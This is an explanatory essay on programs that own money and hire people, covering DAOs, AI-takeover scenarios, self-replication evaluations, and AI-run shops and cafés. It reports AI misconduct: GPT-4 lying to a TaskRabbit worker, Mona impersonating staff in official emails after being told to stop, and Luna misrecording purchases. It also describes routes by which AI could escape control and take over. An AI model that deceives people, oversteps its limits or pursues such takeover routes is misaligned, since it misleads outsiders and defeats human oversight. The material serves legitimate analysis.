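The prospect alarmed LoPucki, who called such companies algorithmic entities. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), he predicted that they would do best in crime because, although they may be worse at business than people, they cannot go to prison. Suppose a person would make $100,000 a year from a lawful business and a program $60,000. In crime, the person would make $150,000 but face a risk of prison that he counts as an $80,000 loss, leaving $70,000. A program that makes $90,000 from the same crime comes out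 $20,000 ahead. Philips, the NSA cryptographer in *Daemon*, has the same worry.

LoPucki thought governments could do little about this, because a company can register wherever the rules are loosest and do business almost anywhere else. Registration fees and taxes brought in more than a quarter of Delaware's revenue in 2005, so a state that tightened its rules would lose customers to rivals. Most American states did not ask who owned or controlled a new company, so they could not tell whether a human did. In a newspaper article also titled *Algorithmic entities* (2018), LoPucki reported a consensus among legal scholars that anyone could lawfully put an algorithm in control of a corporation.

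He listed reasons people might have for starting one, including terrorism, philanthropy and revenge. A dying person, for example, might leave a fortune to a program and set it to pursue "any purpose whatsoever", as Sobol does. LoPucki also wrote that science fiction had never seriously explained how artificial intelligence would gain control, although *Daemon* had done so in detail twelve years earlier. If he had read it, he might have worried less about new companies, because Sobol's program gets most of its power by blackmailing existing ones.

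LoPucki thought a bill requiring companies to name the people who control them had little chance of passing. Congress did pass such a law at the start of 2021, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. Banks would be a more serious obstacle for Bayern's company. Since May 2018 they have had to identify at least one human who controls a company before opening an account for it.

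### The DAO and its theft

Buterin and others launched Ethereum in 2015. Its solution to the problem of who runs the code was simpler than the one his articles had proposed. Every computer on the network runs the same programs, called smart contracts, and checks the others' results. A contract's program includes the rules for paying out its money, so the contract needs no private key that somebody could steal. By then most people said "organization" instead of "corporation", so DAC had become DAO.

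The first DAO to attract wide attention was named The DAO. The German company Slock.it built it as an investment fund without managers. Investors bought tokens that let them vote on which projects it would fund. Hassan and De Filippi report that it raised $150 million from 11,000 people in 2016.

On 17 June a thief began to drain The DAO. Its code let investors withdraw their money, but it sent the money before reducing their balance. The thief had his payments sent to a program of his own, which responded to each one by immediately requesting another, before The DAO had reduced his balance. Someone with a balance of 100 ether (Ethereum's currency) who repeats this 20 times receives 2,000. DuPont (2017), in *Experiments in Algorithmic Governance*, puts the loss at nearly 3.7 million ether, almost a third of the fund.

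No one was in charge of the program, so people had to organise a rescue in public. Fortune recounts that Griff Green, Slock.it's community organiser, posted an emergency alert in a chat channel at 8.15 that morning. The DAO's rules kept the thief from cashing out for several weeks. In July most of Ethereum's users adopted a version of the ledger that gave the money back to the investors. A minority objected that the result the code produced should stand, and they still run the original ledger as Ethereum Classic. Sobol's program does not have this weakness, because nobody can persuade its users to agree to undo what it has done.

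Few people have tried anything closer to StorJ. The company Storj sells storage on other people's computers, but it has staff and owners like any other company. In 2015, the legal scholar Primavera De Filippi made a small working example called Plantoid, a metal flower that collects tips in cryptocurrency and, when it has enough, pays an artist to build another flower. Most DAOs, in contrast, are groups of people who vote on how to spend a shared fund. Hassan and De Filippi found no agreement on whether a DAO must run without people.

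### The law in 2026

American states have since written laws for DAOs, but these generally require people. Wyoming has let DAOs register as LLCs since 2021, and they can declare themselves "algorithmically managed". But somebody must be able to update the code, and the company dissolves if it does nothing for a year. Another Wyoming law, in force since 2024, offers a legal form for non-profit DAOs with at least 100 members. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 barred recognition of AI as a legal person. That would not obviously stop Bayern's method, where the legal person is the company and the program only decides what the company does. No court appears to have ruled on such a company.

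In 2023 a federal judge took another approach to ownerless software, ruling that the Ooki DAO, which ran a trading platform, was a "person" that a regulator could sue. He had let the regulator deliver the court papers through the website's help chat and an online forum, much as Bayern had imagined.

Tornado Cash, a set of Ethereum contracts that mix people's deposits to hide who paid whom, came closer to Brito's program that belongs to nobody. In 2020 its developers gave up the power to change the main contracts. The Treasury put it under sanctions in 2022 after criminals had used it to launder money. In November 2024 an appeals court ruled that the Treasury could not block the unchangeable contracts as property, because nobody could own them. The following August, a jury convicted Roman Storm, one of the developers, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. This fit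 Bayern's expectation that the law would be applied to a program's designer when no owner could be found.

Companies run by AI are still mostly an academic subject. In *Development of management systems using artificial intelligence systems and machine learning methods*, Romanova (2025) says that no country has legislation on autonomous AI in corporate governance, which overlooks Wyoming's algorithmically managed companies. Her examples include an algorithm that a Hong Kong investment firm named to its board in 2014 and a Chinese games company's virtual chief executive. But both businesses have human owners, who can dismiss the software whenever they like.

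*How to Count AIs* (Arbel et al., 2026) proposes an "A-corp", a company owned by humans and run by AI. The A-corp would own the computing power and money its AI managers need, which would tie every action to a human owner whom a court could hold responsible. Arbel and his co-authors also expect the AIs in control to share power only with others that have the same goals, because they would lose resources otherwise. The A-corp as a whole should then behave consistently and respond to fines. The proposal addresses Brito's question by requiring human owners, although an ownerless program prompted the question.

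### Did the novels inspire any of this?

Brito opened with *Daemon* and modelled his website program loosely on it. The others left no record of drawing on the novel. Maxwell's essay does not mention it, Bayern cites Maxwell and Hearn, and neither of Buterin's two articles refers to Suarez.

Two later sources do claim that Suarez's fiction influenced Buterin or Ethereum. Upcarta, a site that collects recommendations, lists a July 2022 post in which the venture capital firm a16z said that the novel "partly inspired" Buterin's ideas about DAOs. The blurb for Herndon and Dryhurst's podcast interview with Suarez, *Daemon, DAO's and Cislunar Exploration with Daniel Suarez*, says that the books "inspired aspects of the formation of Ethereum". Neither quotes Buterin or gives a source. In DL News' *Vitalik Buterin*, he says that DAOs heavily inspired Ethereum, which leaves open where he got the idea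 of DAOs.

People who promoted these programs cited other fiction. Sam Frank's Harper's article *Come With Us If You Want to Live* (2015) describes a Manhattan meeting about Ethereum in February 2014, where a volunteer called the DAO a "*Snow Crash* futuristic idea". *Snow Crash* is Neal Stephenson's 1992 novel about a virtual world full of software agents. An audience member asked about Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films, and the volunteer joked that the code could include the line "If Skynet then exit". Others who wrote about DACs pointed to Charles Stross's *Accelerando* (2005), which has companies that run on scripts.

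Back described self-funding programs eight years before *Daemon*, so Suarez did not originate them. He added the idea of a program that pays people to do what it can't, and StorJ does this too. But Maxwell had a practical reason for it, since his program could not design a web page or find a new host, and he could easily have thought of it without the novels.

Some Bitcoin enthusiasts knew the book. In June 2011, six months before Maxwell's essay, a blog commenter wrote that the Bitcoin community resembled *Daemon*. Buterin told Frank that he had been addicted to *World of Warcraft* for three years, so he was the kind of reader Suarez had in mind. The claim that he read *Daemon* before he wrote about DACs is therefore plausible but unproven.

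## AI risk scenarios in which software pays people to act for it

Writers on the dangers of AI faced the same problem as Suarez. A program can send messages and move money, but somebody has to do the physical work. Unlike the Daemon, the programs they imagine have general intelligence. Most of these writers worry about misaligned AI, whose goals differ from the ones its makers intended, and ask how it could gain power over anything outside a computer.

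### One person who can be paid or fooled

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, described the best-known early scenario of this kind in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). He imagined an AI that has learned to design proteins. It emails its designs to commercial laboratories, which make the proteins to order and mail them out. The AI then needs only one person whom it can pay, blackmail or fool into combining the deliveries. This produces tiny machines that build better machines, and from then on the AI can do without people.

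The person in Yudkowsky's (2006) scenario has much the same role as the contractor in *Daemon* who raises a cable because a work order tells him to. Yudkowsky and Suarez probably did not borrow from each other. Yudkowsky's draft is dated 31 August 2006, more than three months before *Daemon* went on sale, and Suarez had finished his manuscript in 2004.

An AI that needs only one helper could probably find one. If it writes to 10,000 people and one in a thousand would agree, the chance that they all refuse is about 1 in 22,000. It is more doubtful that the AI could design the tiny machines without years of failed experiments. If it couldn't, it would need a staff, with wages, premises and a reason to keep quiet. The Daemon cannot invent anything, so it needs a staff from the start.

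Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, repeated Yudkowsky's scenario in *Superintelligence* (2014) and added that an AI far cleverer than people could manipulate them, break into computers around the world, design weapons and quickly create great wealth for itself or its human allies. An AI with all these abilities would need its allies only briefly.

### Hundreds of millions of copies

*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 Cold Takes post by Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argues that even AI systems with ordinary human abilities would be dangerous if there were enough of them.

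Karnofsky based his estimate of the number of AI copies on a report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, about the computing power that human-level AI would require. Training an AI system takes far more computing than running it. He assumed 10³⁰ calculations for training and 10¹⁴ calculations a second to run one copy. The computing used for training would therefore be enough to run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds (about 300 million years) or 300 million copies for one year. That many copies would equal about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population.

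By the same figures, running one copy for a year costs about $31,500 at a rough 2021 price of $1 for 10¹⁷ calculations. Running around the clock, it covers its costs by earning $3.60 an hour. Karnofsky thought that many copies would have the skills of highly paid people, such as software engineers and financial traders, and could spend the surplus on renting hardware for more copies.

In Karnofsky's account, people could still switch off the computers, so the copies need property of their own. They would use deception, blackmail or an honest offer to recruit human allies to rent it for them. The honest offer is that the AIs will probably end up in charge and will then treat their friends better. In his recording, Sobol makes executives a similar offer, promising them the market share of firms that resist.

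Karnofsky also considered a world where very few such AIs are running. He compared it to "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks", an image he borrowed from the researcher Carl Shulman. Anyone able to rent computers could start a population of these AIs, so a single AI with a few allies and some income might be enough to start one.

### Who would coordinate them?

Karnofsky asked readers to assume that the AIs would work together against humanity, and put off the question of why they might. *Some thoughts on AI could defeat all of us combined*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that his argument depends heavily on this assumption. Bribing officials, deploying robots and securing a base all seem to require a central planner with a constantly updated picture of the world. The post asked whether that picture would have to be as good as the American military's, and what alarms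 an AI would set off while building it.

Other readers on the forum doubted that the AIs would share a goal, because even a small difference between two powerful systems might make them rivals. Karnofsky replied that nobody knows, but that AIs developed by very similar methods would probably resemble one another more than they resemble people. Another reader doubted that anyone could manage so many new workers, since an ordinary firm would struggle with a thousand new employees arriving on the same day.

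The Daemon manages without a central planner only because Sobol made the plan beforehand, which readers found the hardest part of the story to believe. Karnofsky's AIs could plan as they went along, but they would then have to agree on their plans, which the Daemon's components never have to do.

### Well-paid builders

*Freedom™* leaves open what would happen to the operatives if machines learned to do their work. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, offers one answer. In the worse of its two endings, a company lets its AI design a successor, Agent-5, which is secretly loyal to its predecessor, not the company. Agent-5 is brilliant and charming, and by 2028 officials accept nearly all its advice.

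Governments then set up special economic zones, where Agent-5 plans the building of new factories. Investors put in trillions of dollars. People who have lost their jobs to AI move there for very high pay and shares in the companies. Agent-5 instructs them in every detail through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses, because its designs are generations ahead of anything they know.

Strangers in *Daemon* also assemble a weapon by following directions from their phones, and operatives in *Freedom™* wear glasses that show them what to do. These similarities do not show that *AI 2027* borrowed from Suarez, since technology companies were already selling smart glasses in 2025. Agent-5 gives its workers such detailed instructions because they could not understand the design, while the Daemon does so partly because its helpers might refuse if they understood.

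In the race ending of AI 2027, the AI needs hired people only temporarily. By the end of 2028 the factories make a million robots a month, and a year later people are useful only in a few niche industries. In 2030 the AI that has replaced Agent-5 kills nearly everyone. Until then it treats people generously and provides a luxurious income to those who no longer work, so workers can't infer from good treatment what it will do once it can manage without them. AI 2027 describes its account of such an AI as a guess, like predicting the moves of a much better chess player.

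In Joshua Clymer's story *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* (2025), an AI destroys most of civilisation while robots are still scarce, so it has to keep some of the survivors at work rebuilding industry.

### Could a program support itself?

The stories depend on an AI being able to get money. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, examined this in a November 2024 study of "rogue replication", in which AI agents copy themselves and pay their own costs outside anyone's control. One source of income it considered was business email compromise, in which criminals trick a firm into paying the wrong account. METR found no decisive barrier to such agents becoming numerous.

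Fraud would not pay for a population like Karnofsky's, however. Victims reported about $2.9 billion of these losses to the FBI in 2023. If AI agents took 5 per cent of that, they would have $145 million, enough to run about 4,600 copies for a year at the price above, or 46,000 if computing cost a tenth as much. To run hundreds of millions of copies, the agents would need ordinary customers, or investors like those in *AI 2027*.

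METR nevertheless gave the threat a lower priority than others. A good argument for this ranking is that an agent must first escape its developer or find someone willing to release it, and by then people with access to the same model could be using it for the same frauds.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the abilities separately. Its *RepliBench*, introduced in April 2025, has 20 groups of tasks covering four things an agent would need to do: obtain its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), get money or computing power, install itself on new machines, and stay there. The tests ran in a closed environment, mostly with simulated versions of outside services.

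The tests of whether models could obtain resources included opening an account with a cloud computing company and passing a simplified version of a bank's identity check. In other tasks, the models handled cryptocurrency payments and tried to persuade simulated people to give them money. They used the websites and made payments well and had some success with persuasion, but all of them failed the identity check. AISI concluded that they would struggle to use ordinary banks without human helpers. These helpers would provide proof of identity, rather than the physical work that Yudkowsky's AI needed from a person.

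The best model scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 task groups, and on 9 of them in their hardest versions. The score measures how often a model succeeds at least once in ten attempts, so a model that succeeds only 7 per cent of the time would pass the 50 per cent mark if its attempts were independent. One success in ten may be enough for a thief who can keep trying, but the nine failures also matter for a program that must keep paying rent on a server.

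These scores are now out of date. In December 2025 AISI reported results for 11 of the 20 groups. The best model of early 2023 had succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, while two models passed 60 per cent by the summer of 2025. According to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, models were by then best at getting money and computing power and weaker at installing themselves and staying in place. Even a perfect score would not prove that a model could replicate in the real world, or that it would try to without instructions.

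AI systems then quickly got better at installing copies of models on other computers. In May 2026 Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI abilities, reported that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 broke into test computers and set up a working copy of an AI model there in 81 per cent of attempts. An older model from the Chinese company Alibaba succeeded in 6 to 19 per cent. The test computers had known kinds of security weakness, so the results do not show how often this would work against well-defended machines. But the ability matters for the economics, because a program that steals computing power does not have to earn money to rent it. The Daemon steals most of its computing power.

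### The agent as an owner of capital

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, April 2026) combines work on programs that own money with work on AI risk. It defines a self-sovereign agent as a lasting AI system that acquires the resources to keep itself running and acts without continuing human involvement. Qu, Zhao and colleagues expect such agents soon and describe four levels leading to them.

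At the lowest level, an agent uses tools but depends on a human sponsor to pay its bills. At the second, it has its own money and covers its costs, but whoever runs its computer can still switch it off. At the third, it rents other computers and starts copies of itself, and at the fourth, it also rewrites its own methods when conditions change. Maxwell's StorJ would have reached the third level, and hired people would have done some of the rewriting that a fourth-level agent does itself.

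An agent reaches the second level when its expected income at least equals its costs, which Qu and colleagues divide into running the AI model, outside tools, rented computers, payment fees, and failed attempts. They cite an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in roughly a week. They also cite a model whose maker advertises a running cost of about $1 an hour. At that price, running the blogging agent day and night for a week would have cost about $168, leaving about $32 to cover its other costs.

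Failed attempts can be an agent's largest cost. In a 2025 test built from real freelance projects, such as architectural design and 3D animation, the best agents completed only 2.5 per cent to a professional standard. At that rate, an agent needs an average of 40 attempts for each job it gets paid for. If each attempt costs $10 (an invented figure), the job must pay more than $400 for the agent to make a profit, and the agent must also withstand complaints from the other 39 clients. Agents have become much more capable since, especially at programming, so the 2.5 per cent rate is better as an illustration than as a forecast.

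At the third level, copies must start faster than other people shut them down. Suppose each copy makes a profit of $5 a day and a new one costs $60 to set up. Each can pay for its first new copy after 12 days. If copies last 20 days on average, their number grows, and if they last ten, they die out. Hosting companies can therefore stop the spread without catching every copy, as long as they shut down enough of them soon enough. Qu and colleagues accept that centralised control would make such agents rarer, but argue that it could not rule them out.

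They then suggest that such an agent could spend its money on RentAHuman, a website where AI agents hire people for physical jobs, and so become an employer and one of a new class of "capital owners". This troubles them because people built AI to serve human welfare, and here people would serve the survival and growth of a program. They also expect agents that work day and night to lower the pay of freelance programmers. An agent could thus help create the cheap labour it later hires, though they don't draw that conclusion.

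A job from a program need not be worse than a job from a person. StorJ, for example, would have paid its web designers for work they chose to do. The job becomes worse when nobody is accountable for what the employer does. Qu and colleagues suggest that courts might be able to freeze an agent's funds and still hold responsible the people who released it or profited from it. They doubt that punishment afterwards would be enough, because an agent that works in many countries may have no identifiable owner. So they also favour prevention, such as watching for unusual automated purchases of computing power.

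### Two writers who name the novel

Qu and colleagues fear that an agent seeking profit might drift into crime because it pays better, and they imagine one that runs a drug business through human contractors. They compare it to the program in *Daemon*, which they say arranges the deaths of two programmers "by recruiting human killers". The Daemon does recruit killers later, but the contractor who helps kill one of the programmers, Joseph Pavlos, doesn't know he is doing so. The actual plot would have supported their argument better, because it shows that a program can use people to commit a crime without finding any criminals.

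The other citation is in a post on a personal blog, *A grim stealth takeoff scenario* (November 2025), in which michael-dean-k imagines an AI that escapes a laboratory as billions of small programs. A footnote describes the Daemon as a script spread over thousands of captured servers, which recruits people through a game-like interface and pays them in cash or status. The footnote is attached to a sentence about the programs moving between servers, so the novel serves mainly as an example of software that doesn't run in any single place. The AI in the scenario starts paying and blackmailing people only when it faces a shutdown.

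Both citations came after the idea was well established, and neither shows that the novel influenced it. Karnofsky's essay mentions the *Terminator* films but not Suarez, and his sources are Bostrom, Cotra and a popular technology blog.

### How the scenarios differ from the Daemon

| | The Daemon | Karnofsky's AI copies | Agent-5 | A self-sovereign agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of money | Sobol's fortune, then a levy on companies | Skilled work, research and trading | Investors, governments and customers | Online work and trading, perhaps crime |
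| Need for secrecy | Hides until companies cannot remove it | Hides its aims and some of its computers | Hides only its aims | None, unless it breaks the law |
| How it gets people | Games, threats, pay and later reputation | Deception, threats and promises | High pay and shares | Hiring websites |
| Who sets the goal | Sobol, before he dies | Nobody on purpose | The AI that designed it | Its developer |
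| General intelligence | None | About human level | Far above human | Enough to earn a living |

Every company that pays the Daemon's levy would be glad to see the program gone, so Sobol has to make resistance dangerous. Agent-5, the AI in *AI 2027*, is much harder to oppose because its backers are getting rich and defend it without being threatened. Its secret is also easier to keep, since a firm can find missing money in its accounts, as one does in *Daemon*, but nobody can audit an AI's goals.

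The risk scenarios include little about why people might be loyal to the software. Their human helpers are mostly dupes, victims or employees. Suarez recognized that people also want rank, company and a cause, and in *Freedom™* he gave the software's recruits votes. Of the scenarios, Karnofsky's honest offer comes closest to this, though it is the kind of bargain an occupying army makes with collaborators.

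Of the three scenarios, the self-sovereign agent is most like the Daemon in its goals. Qu and colleagues limit their analysis to agents that change their methods but keep the objective their developer gave them, such as survival or steady income. The Daemon also keeps its author's purpose after Sobol's death. In the other two scenarios, no human intended the AI's purpose, so finding the programmers would not explain what it was trying to do.

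The weakest part of the novel is that the Daemon depends on a dead genius who thought of everything. A generally intelligent AI model doesn't need one, because it can read a news report that nobody foresaw and change its plan. The Daemon's rules can't object to instructions, so in the novels only people can refuse, but an AI model that understands its instructions can also object to them. During the RepliBench tests, AISI saw some models notice that they were in a simulation and refuse to continue, and others skip steps that seemed ethically dubious.

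## AI agents that hire people, 2023 to 2026

The first well-known case of an AI model hiring somebody was also a test, but the person it hired was real. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose testing team later became METR, examined whether the model could copy itself and cover its own costs. OpenAI included a few lines from one run in its report on the model, and the press retold them as the story of an AI that tricked a man into getting it past a security check.

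### The TaskRabbit worker

The run involved TaskRabbit, an online service for hiring people to do odd jobs, and 2Captcha, an online service that solves captchas for a fee. Captchas are puzzles that websites use to keep programs out.

According to the Alignment Research Center's *The TaskRabbit example*, the testers decided that GPT-4 would hire someone. They told it that it could not solve captchas, that it wanted a 2Captcha account, and that opening one required solving a captcha, so its task was to get a human to solve the captcha. They gave it a TaskRabbit account, a false name (Mary Brown) and a debit card with $250. GPT-4 had no web browser, so a researcher followed its instructions for typing and clicking and described each page to it in text.

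GPT-4 itself wrote the advertisement, offered $20, picked a worker from the list and answered his questions, and he had the account open in about 15 minutes. When GPT-4 tried to log in, it faced another captcha and proposed passing it to another copy of itself, which could not have solved it either. The researcher replaced this line with one pointing out that the worker could solve captchas. GPT-4 then sent him a picture of the puzzle, and he replied with the answer.

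Another captcha followed, and the worker asked, laughing, whether he was dealing with a robot. GPT-4 wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it was one and should make up an excuse. It told him that it had a vision impairment. He solved the puzzle, and the model gave him five stars and a 10 per cent tip. By then the captcha had timed out, and the researcher ended the run, so GPT-4 never got into the account.

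The blogger thinkingaides, in *How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4*, complains that very few people who heard the story knew about the debit card or the job the testers had set. That is a fair complaint about the hiring but not about the lie, which nobody suggested, although the testers had already given the model a false name. The worker was in much the same position as the contractor who raises the cable in *Daemon*, except that nobody got hurt.

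### A vending machine at Anthropic

Andon Labs, a start-up founded by Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, later gave AI agents whole businesses to run. According to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), the aim is to expose safety problems before they can do widespread harm.

In one early trial, in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran a shop in the San Francisco office of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The shop was a small fridge with some baskets and a tablet for payment. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Project Vend*, quotes the instructions, which told the model that it owned the business, should stock popular products at a profit, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web and keep notes. Andon Labs staff restocked the shop, so the model was already directing human labour, though it could not choose who did the work.

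Anthropic reported that the model lost money in the first month. It sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. On 1 April it announced that it would deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer.

Petersson now treats vending as the easy case. In June 2026 he said that after six months the machine was doing so well that it had become boring, and that he doubted humans could do much better (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*). But in December 2025 *Wall Street Journal* journalists talked their own machine into giving away its entire stock. Both reports make sense if the agent deals well with ordinary customers but badly with those who set out to cheat it.

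Handling requests from many people also caused problems. Vendo, another of the company's agents, bought supplies for a Fortune conference in June 2026 and received requests from about 25 of the magazine's journalists. It rejected a forged letter on hotel notepaper and refused to buy firearms. But it lost track of several orders, recorded items as bought when they weren't, and ordered everything the night before the event.

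### Luna's shop in San Francisco

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that the company gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit, specifying little else. Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, designed the brand, chose the stock, prices and opening hours, and commissioned a mural. It monitors the shop through security cameras and deals with people by email and phone. The founders signed the three-year lease themselves.

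According to blooloop's *Andon Market*, before the shop opened Luna found painters on the review site Yelp, sent them an enquiry, gave them instructions by phone and paid them when they finished. It also found a contractor to build the furniture and put up shelves.

Luna advertised for permanent staff on the jobs site Indeed and interviewed applicants by phone. The founders told Good Morning America that they only watched. They saw Luna turn down applicants with computer science backgrounds for having no retail experience, though they would have expected those applicants to suit the job. Luna hired two people, Felix and Kaia.

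Luna told applicants that it was an AI if they asked directly, but Andon Labs concedes that it "didn't always lead with it", so some people may have got partway through an application without knowing. According to Moneywise, Felix was wary at first because of AI scams. Luna still behaved better than GPT-4, which lied when asked a direct question.

Luna scheduled nobody to work on the second day, and a system error led it to try to hire someone in Afghanistan. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that keeps a public list of harm done by AI, added the shop to it that month. The entry, *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), counts Luna's false statements and its surveillance of workers as harm that has already happened. The surveillance would be hard to remove, because Luna can see the shop only through the cameras.

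### How much did Luna decide?

Petersson has described his company's businesses as having no human decision-makers. Luna gave a more modest account in *On Running a Real Business*, a post from the shop's thirteenth day. It wrote that it made dozens of decisions a day, such as ordering tinned seafood and changing the staff schedule, mostly without human input. When a tool broke or it was uncertain about strategy, it asked "the Board", meaning the people at Andon Labs. It added that it was responsible for the outcomes, including if the shop failed.

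An agent's description of its own independence is weak evidence, and this one was partly wrong. Andon Labs' operations team approves significant purchases, and the company pays the wages and bears the losses.

The post also asked whether Luna could dismiss staff and answered "technically yes". In August 2026 this became a practical question because one worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it, so it gave warnings and arranged extra training but went no further. Andon Labs eventually told it to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, which people at the company reviewed and carried out.

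Petersson remarked that a human boss would probably have acted much sooner. Luna was a lax employer, not the ruthless one that readers of *Daemon* may expect, partly because of its memory. It can handle a case that no rule covers but may not recall the rule it wrote for that case, whereas Sobol's program has a fixed list of rules and never loses one.

### The shop's accounts

By mid-September 2026 Luna had $60,000 left of its $100,000, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which draws on reports in SFGate and *IEEE Spectrum*. Revenue was far below the cost of running the AI model. If losses continued at $40,000 every five months, the money would run out in about the spring of 2027, with two years left on the lease. The losses may slow, since the first months included the cost of fitting out the shop.

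The SFGate reporter had to buy a drink from Luna by telephone, although Felix was standing at the counter. He asked for an Olipop, a brand of soda, and Luna replied that the shop didn't sell lollipops. Felix told *IEEE Spectrum* that it was "almost like I'm running the store", with an AI that has a checklist. Luna keeps mistaking an electrical cover for a loose coaster and asking him to pick it up. When it tells him to check something in the back, he sometimes ignores it because he would have to leave the shop floor unattended. He still called it a decent manager because it is flexible about time off.

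Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, wrote that the shop had "no clear purpose for existing beyond as a marketing tool". Andon Labs had said in April that it was not running the shop for economic opportunity. In September it began offering outsiders Pion, the software behind its businesses, as a research preview with a waiting list. That strengthens Barmann's suspicion, although the shop's public losses and its trouble hearing customers correctly make it a strange choice of advertisement.

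### Mona's café in Stockholm

The company's other large trial, Andon Café, opened in Stockholm on 18 April 2026. Its manager, Mona, runs on Google's Gemini and had a budget of about $21,000. According to Business Today (2026), Mona chose the coffee beans, set the menu prices and managed the accounts, and most customers did not know that the manager was not human.

Mona arranged electricity and internet, obtained permits, opened accounts with wholesalers and hired two people after telephone interviews. Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?* reports that one of them, a barista named Grzelczak, thought the advertisement was a joke because it appeared on 1 April, but he got the job after a 30-minute interview. He was happy with his pay but less happy with his right to disconnect from work. Mona gives the staff instructions through Slack and can send them at any hour.

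Mona handled the purchasing badly, according to the company's own list, which Simon Willison (2026) quotes in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*. It ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove and suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, but the staff pointed out that they would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches, 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves. The baristas put the oddest purchases on a shelf where customers could see them and named it the Hall of Shame. On some days Mona ordered the bread too late, and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu.

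In *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026), Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs attributes this to the limited amount of text the model can take in at once. When the record of an old order drops out of that text, Mona can no longer tell that it placed the order. A stock spreadsheet would solve much of the problem.

Some of Mona's errors affected people outside the trial. It applied to the police for permission to put tables outside and enclosed a sketch of a street it had never seen, and the police sent it back. It emailed suppliers with the subject line "EMERGENCY" to undo its own mistakes. According to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, Mona also wrote to the alcohol licensing department in the name of an Andon Labs employee, reasoning that officials would answer a human faster. Andon Labs told it to stop, but it then wrote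 in another employee's name.

Willison thinks it is unethical to take up the time of people who never agreed to take part, and wants a human to approve any message that affects outsiders. Approval would reduce the independence that Andon Labs wants to test. But the company could record what Mona would have sent, hold back the bad messages and still learn nearly as much.

The café took in more than $5,700 in its first weeks, but by early May less than $5,000 of the original budget remained, as Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reported. Andon Labs hoped the spending reflected one-off setup costs. In *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*, Tuutti (2026) reported in November that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that running the model often cost as much as the day's revenue or more. To match the spring average of at least $230 a day, ten customers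 would each have to spend at least $23. Luna had warned in its post on the San Francisco shop that novelty brings people in only once.

### What would count as evidence

Neither trial was a controlled experiment. Each had one site, a handful of staff and no similar human-managed shop for comparison, and some customers came only because an AI was in charge. Felix's praise and Grzelczak's complaint are useful, but they are only two opinions. Nobody seems to have randomly assigned workers to a human or an AI manager and followed them for months.

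The nearest large study covers only recruitment. In *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel studied about 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs in the Philippines, randomly assigning some to an interview with a human recruiter and others to one with an AI voice. Human recruiters then made every hiring decision. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12 per cent more likely to receive an offer, 18 per cent more likely to start work and 17 per cent more likely to stay for at least a month. When applicants could choose, 78 per cent chose the AI. These results make Luna's interviews look less eccentric, but they are little evidence of how Luna performs as a boss, because an interview takes one conversation and Luna's worst failure was not remembering a rule over several months.

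### RentAHuman

People can connect an AI agent to RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, to hire somebody. Its makers built it in a day and a half, according to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*. Workers list their skills and hourly rates. An agent or a person posts a task and chooses among the applicants, and the site holds the payment until the customer approves proof of the work. Software can do all this through separate channels instead of the web page.

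RentAHuman claimed 470,000 workers soon after its launch and more than 776,000 by July. In December, its page *Hire humans for any task* advertised more than 787,000 profiles, so growth had nearly stopped. A profile shows only that somebody signed up, and the company doesn't publish the number of paid tasks.

The best measurements come from *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026), which covers all 303 tasks publicly visible on 20 February 2026. Customers posted 204 of them through the ordinary web page. The other 99, about a third, came through the software channels.

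That third does not measure how many tasks came from AI agents, because a person can use a software channel and an agent can operate a web page. The pace of posting is a better clue. One account posted 20 tasks with a typical gap of 28 seconds, which suggests a program, though the program may only have been posting a list that somebody wrote. Workers could not tell whether a customer was an agent either, because the site labelled the customer as human in 300 of the 303 cases, including every task that came through a software channel.

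There is even less evidence of completed work. The site marked 37 tasks as completed, but 35 of those had no worker assigned. The 303 tasks offered 12,049 places, since some needed hundreds of people to follow a social media account. Mehta and Deshkumar put the number of filled places at roughly 100 in one part of their paper and 300 in another. Even the higher number is only about one place in forty, and a filled place does not prove that anybody got paid. One of the two researchers followed an Instagram page for a listed task, sent in proof and never heard back.

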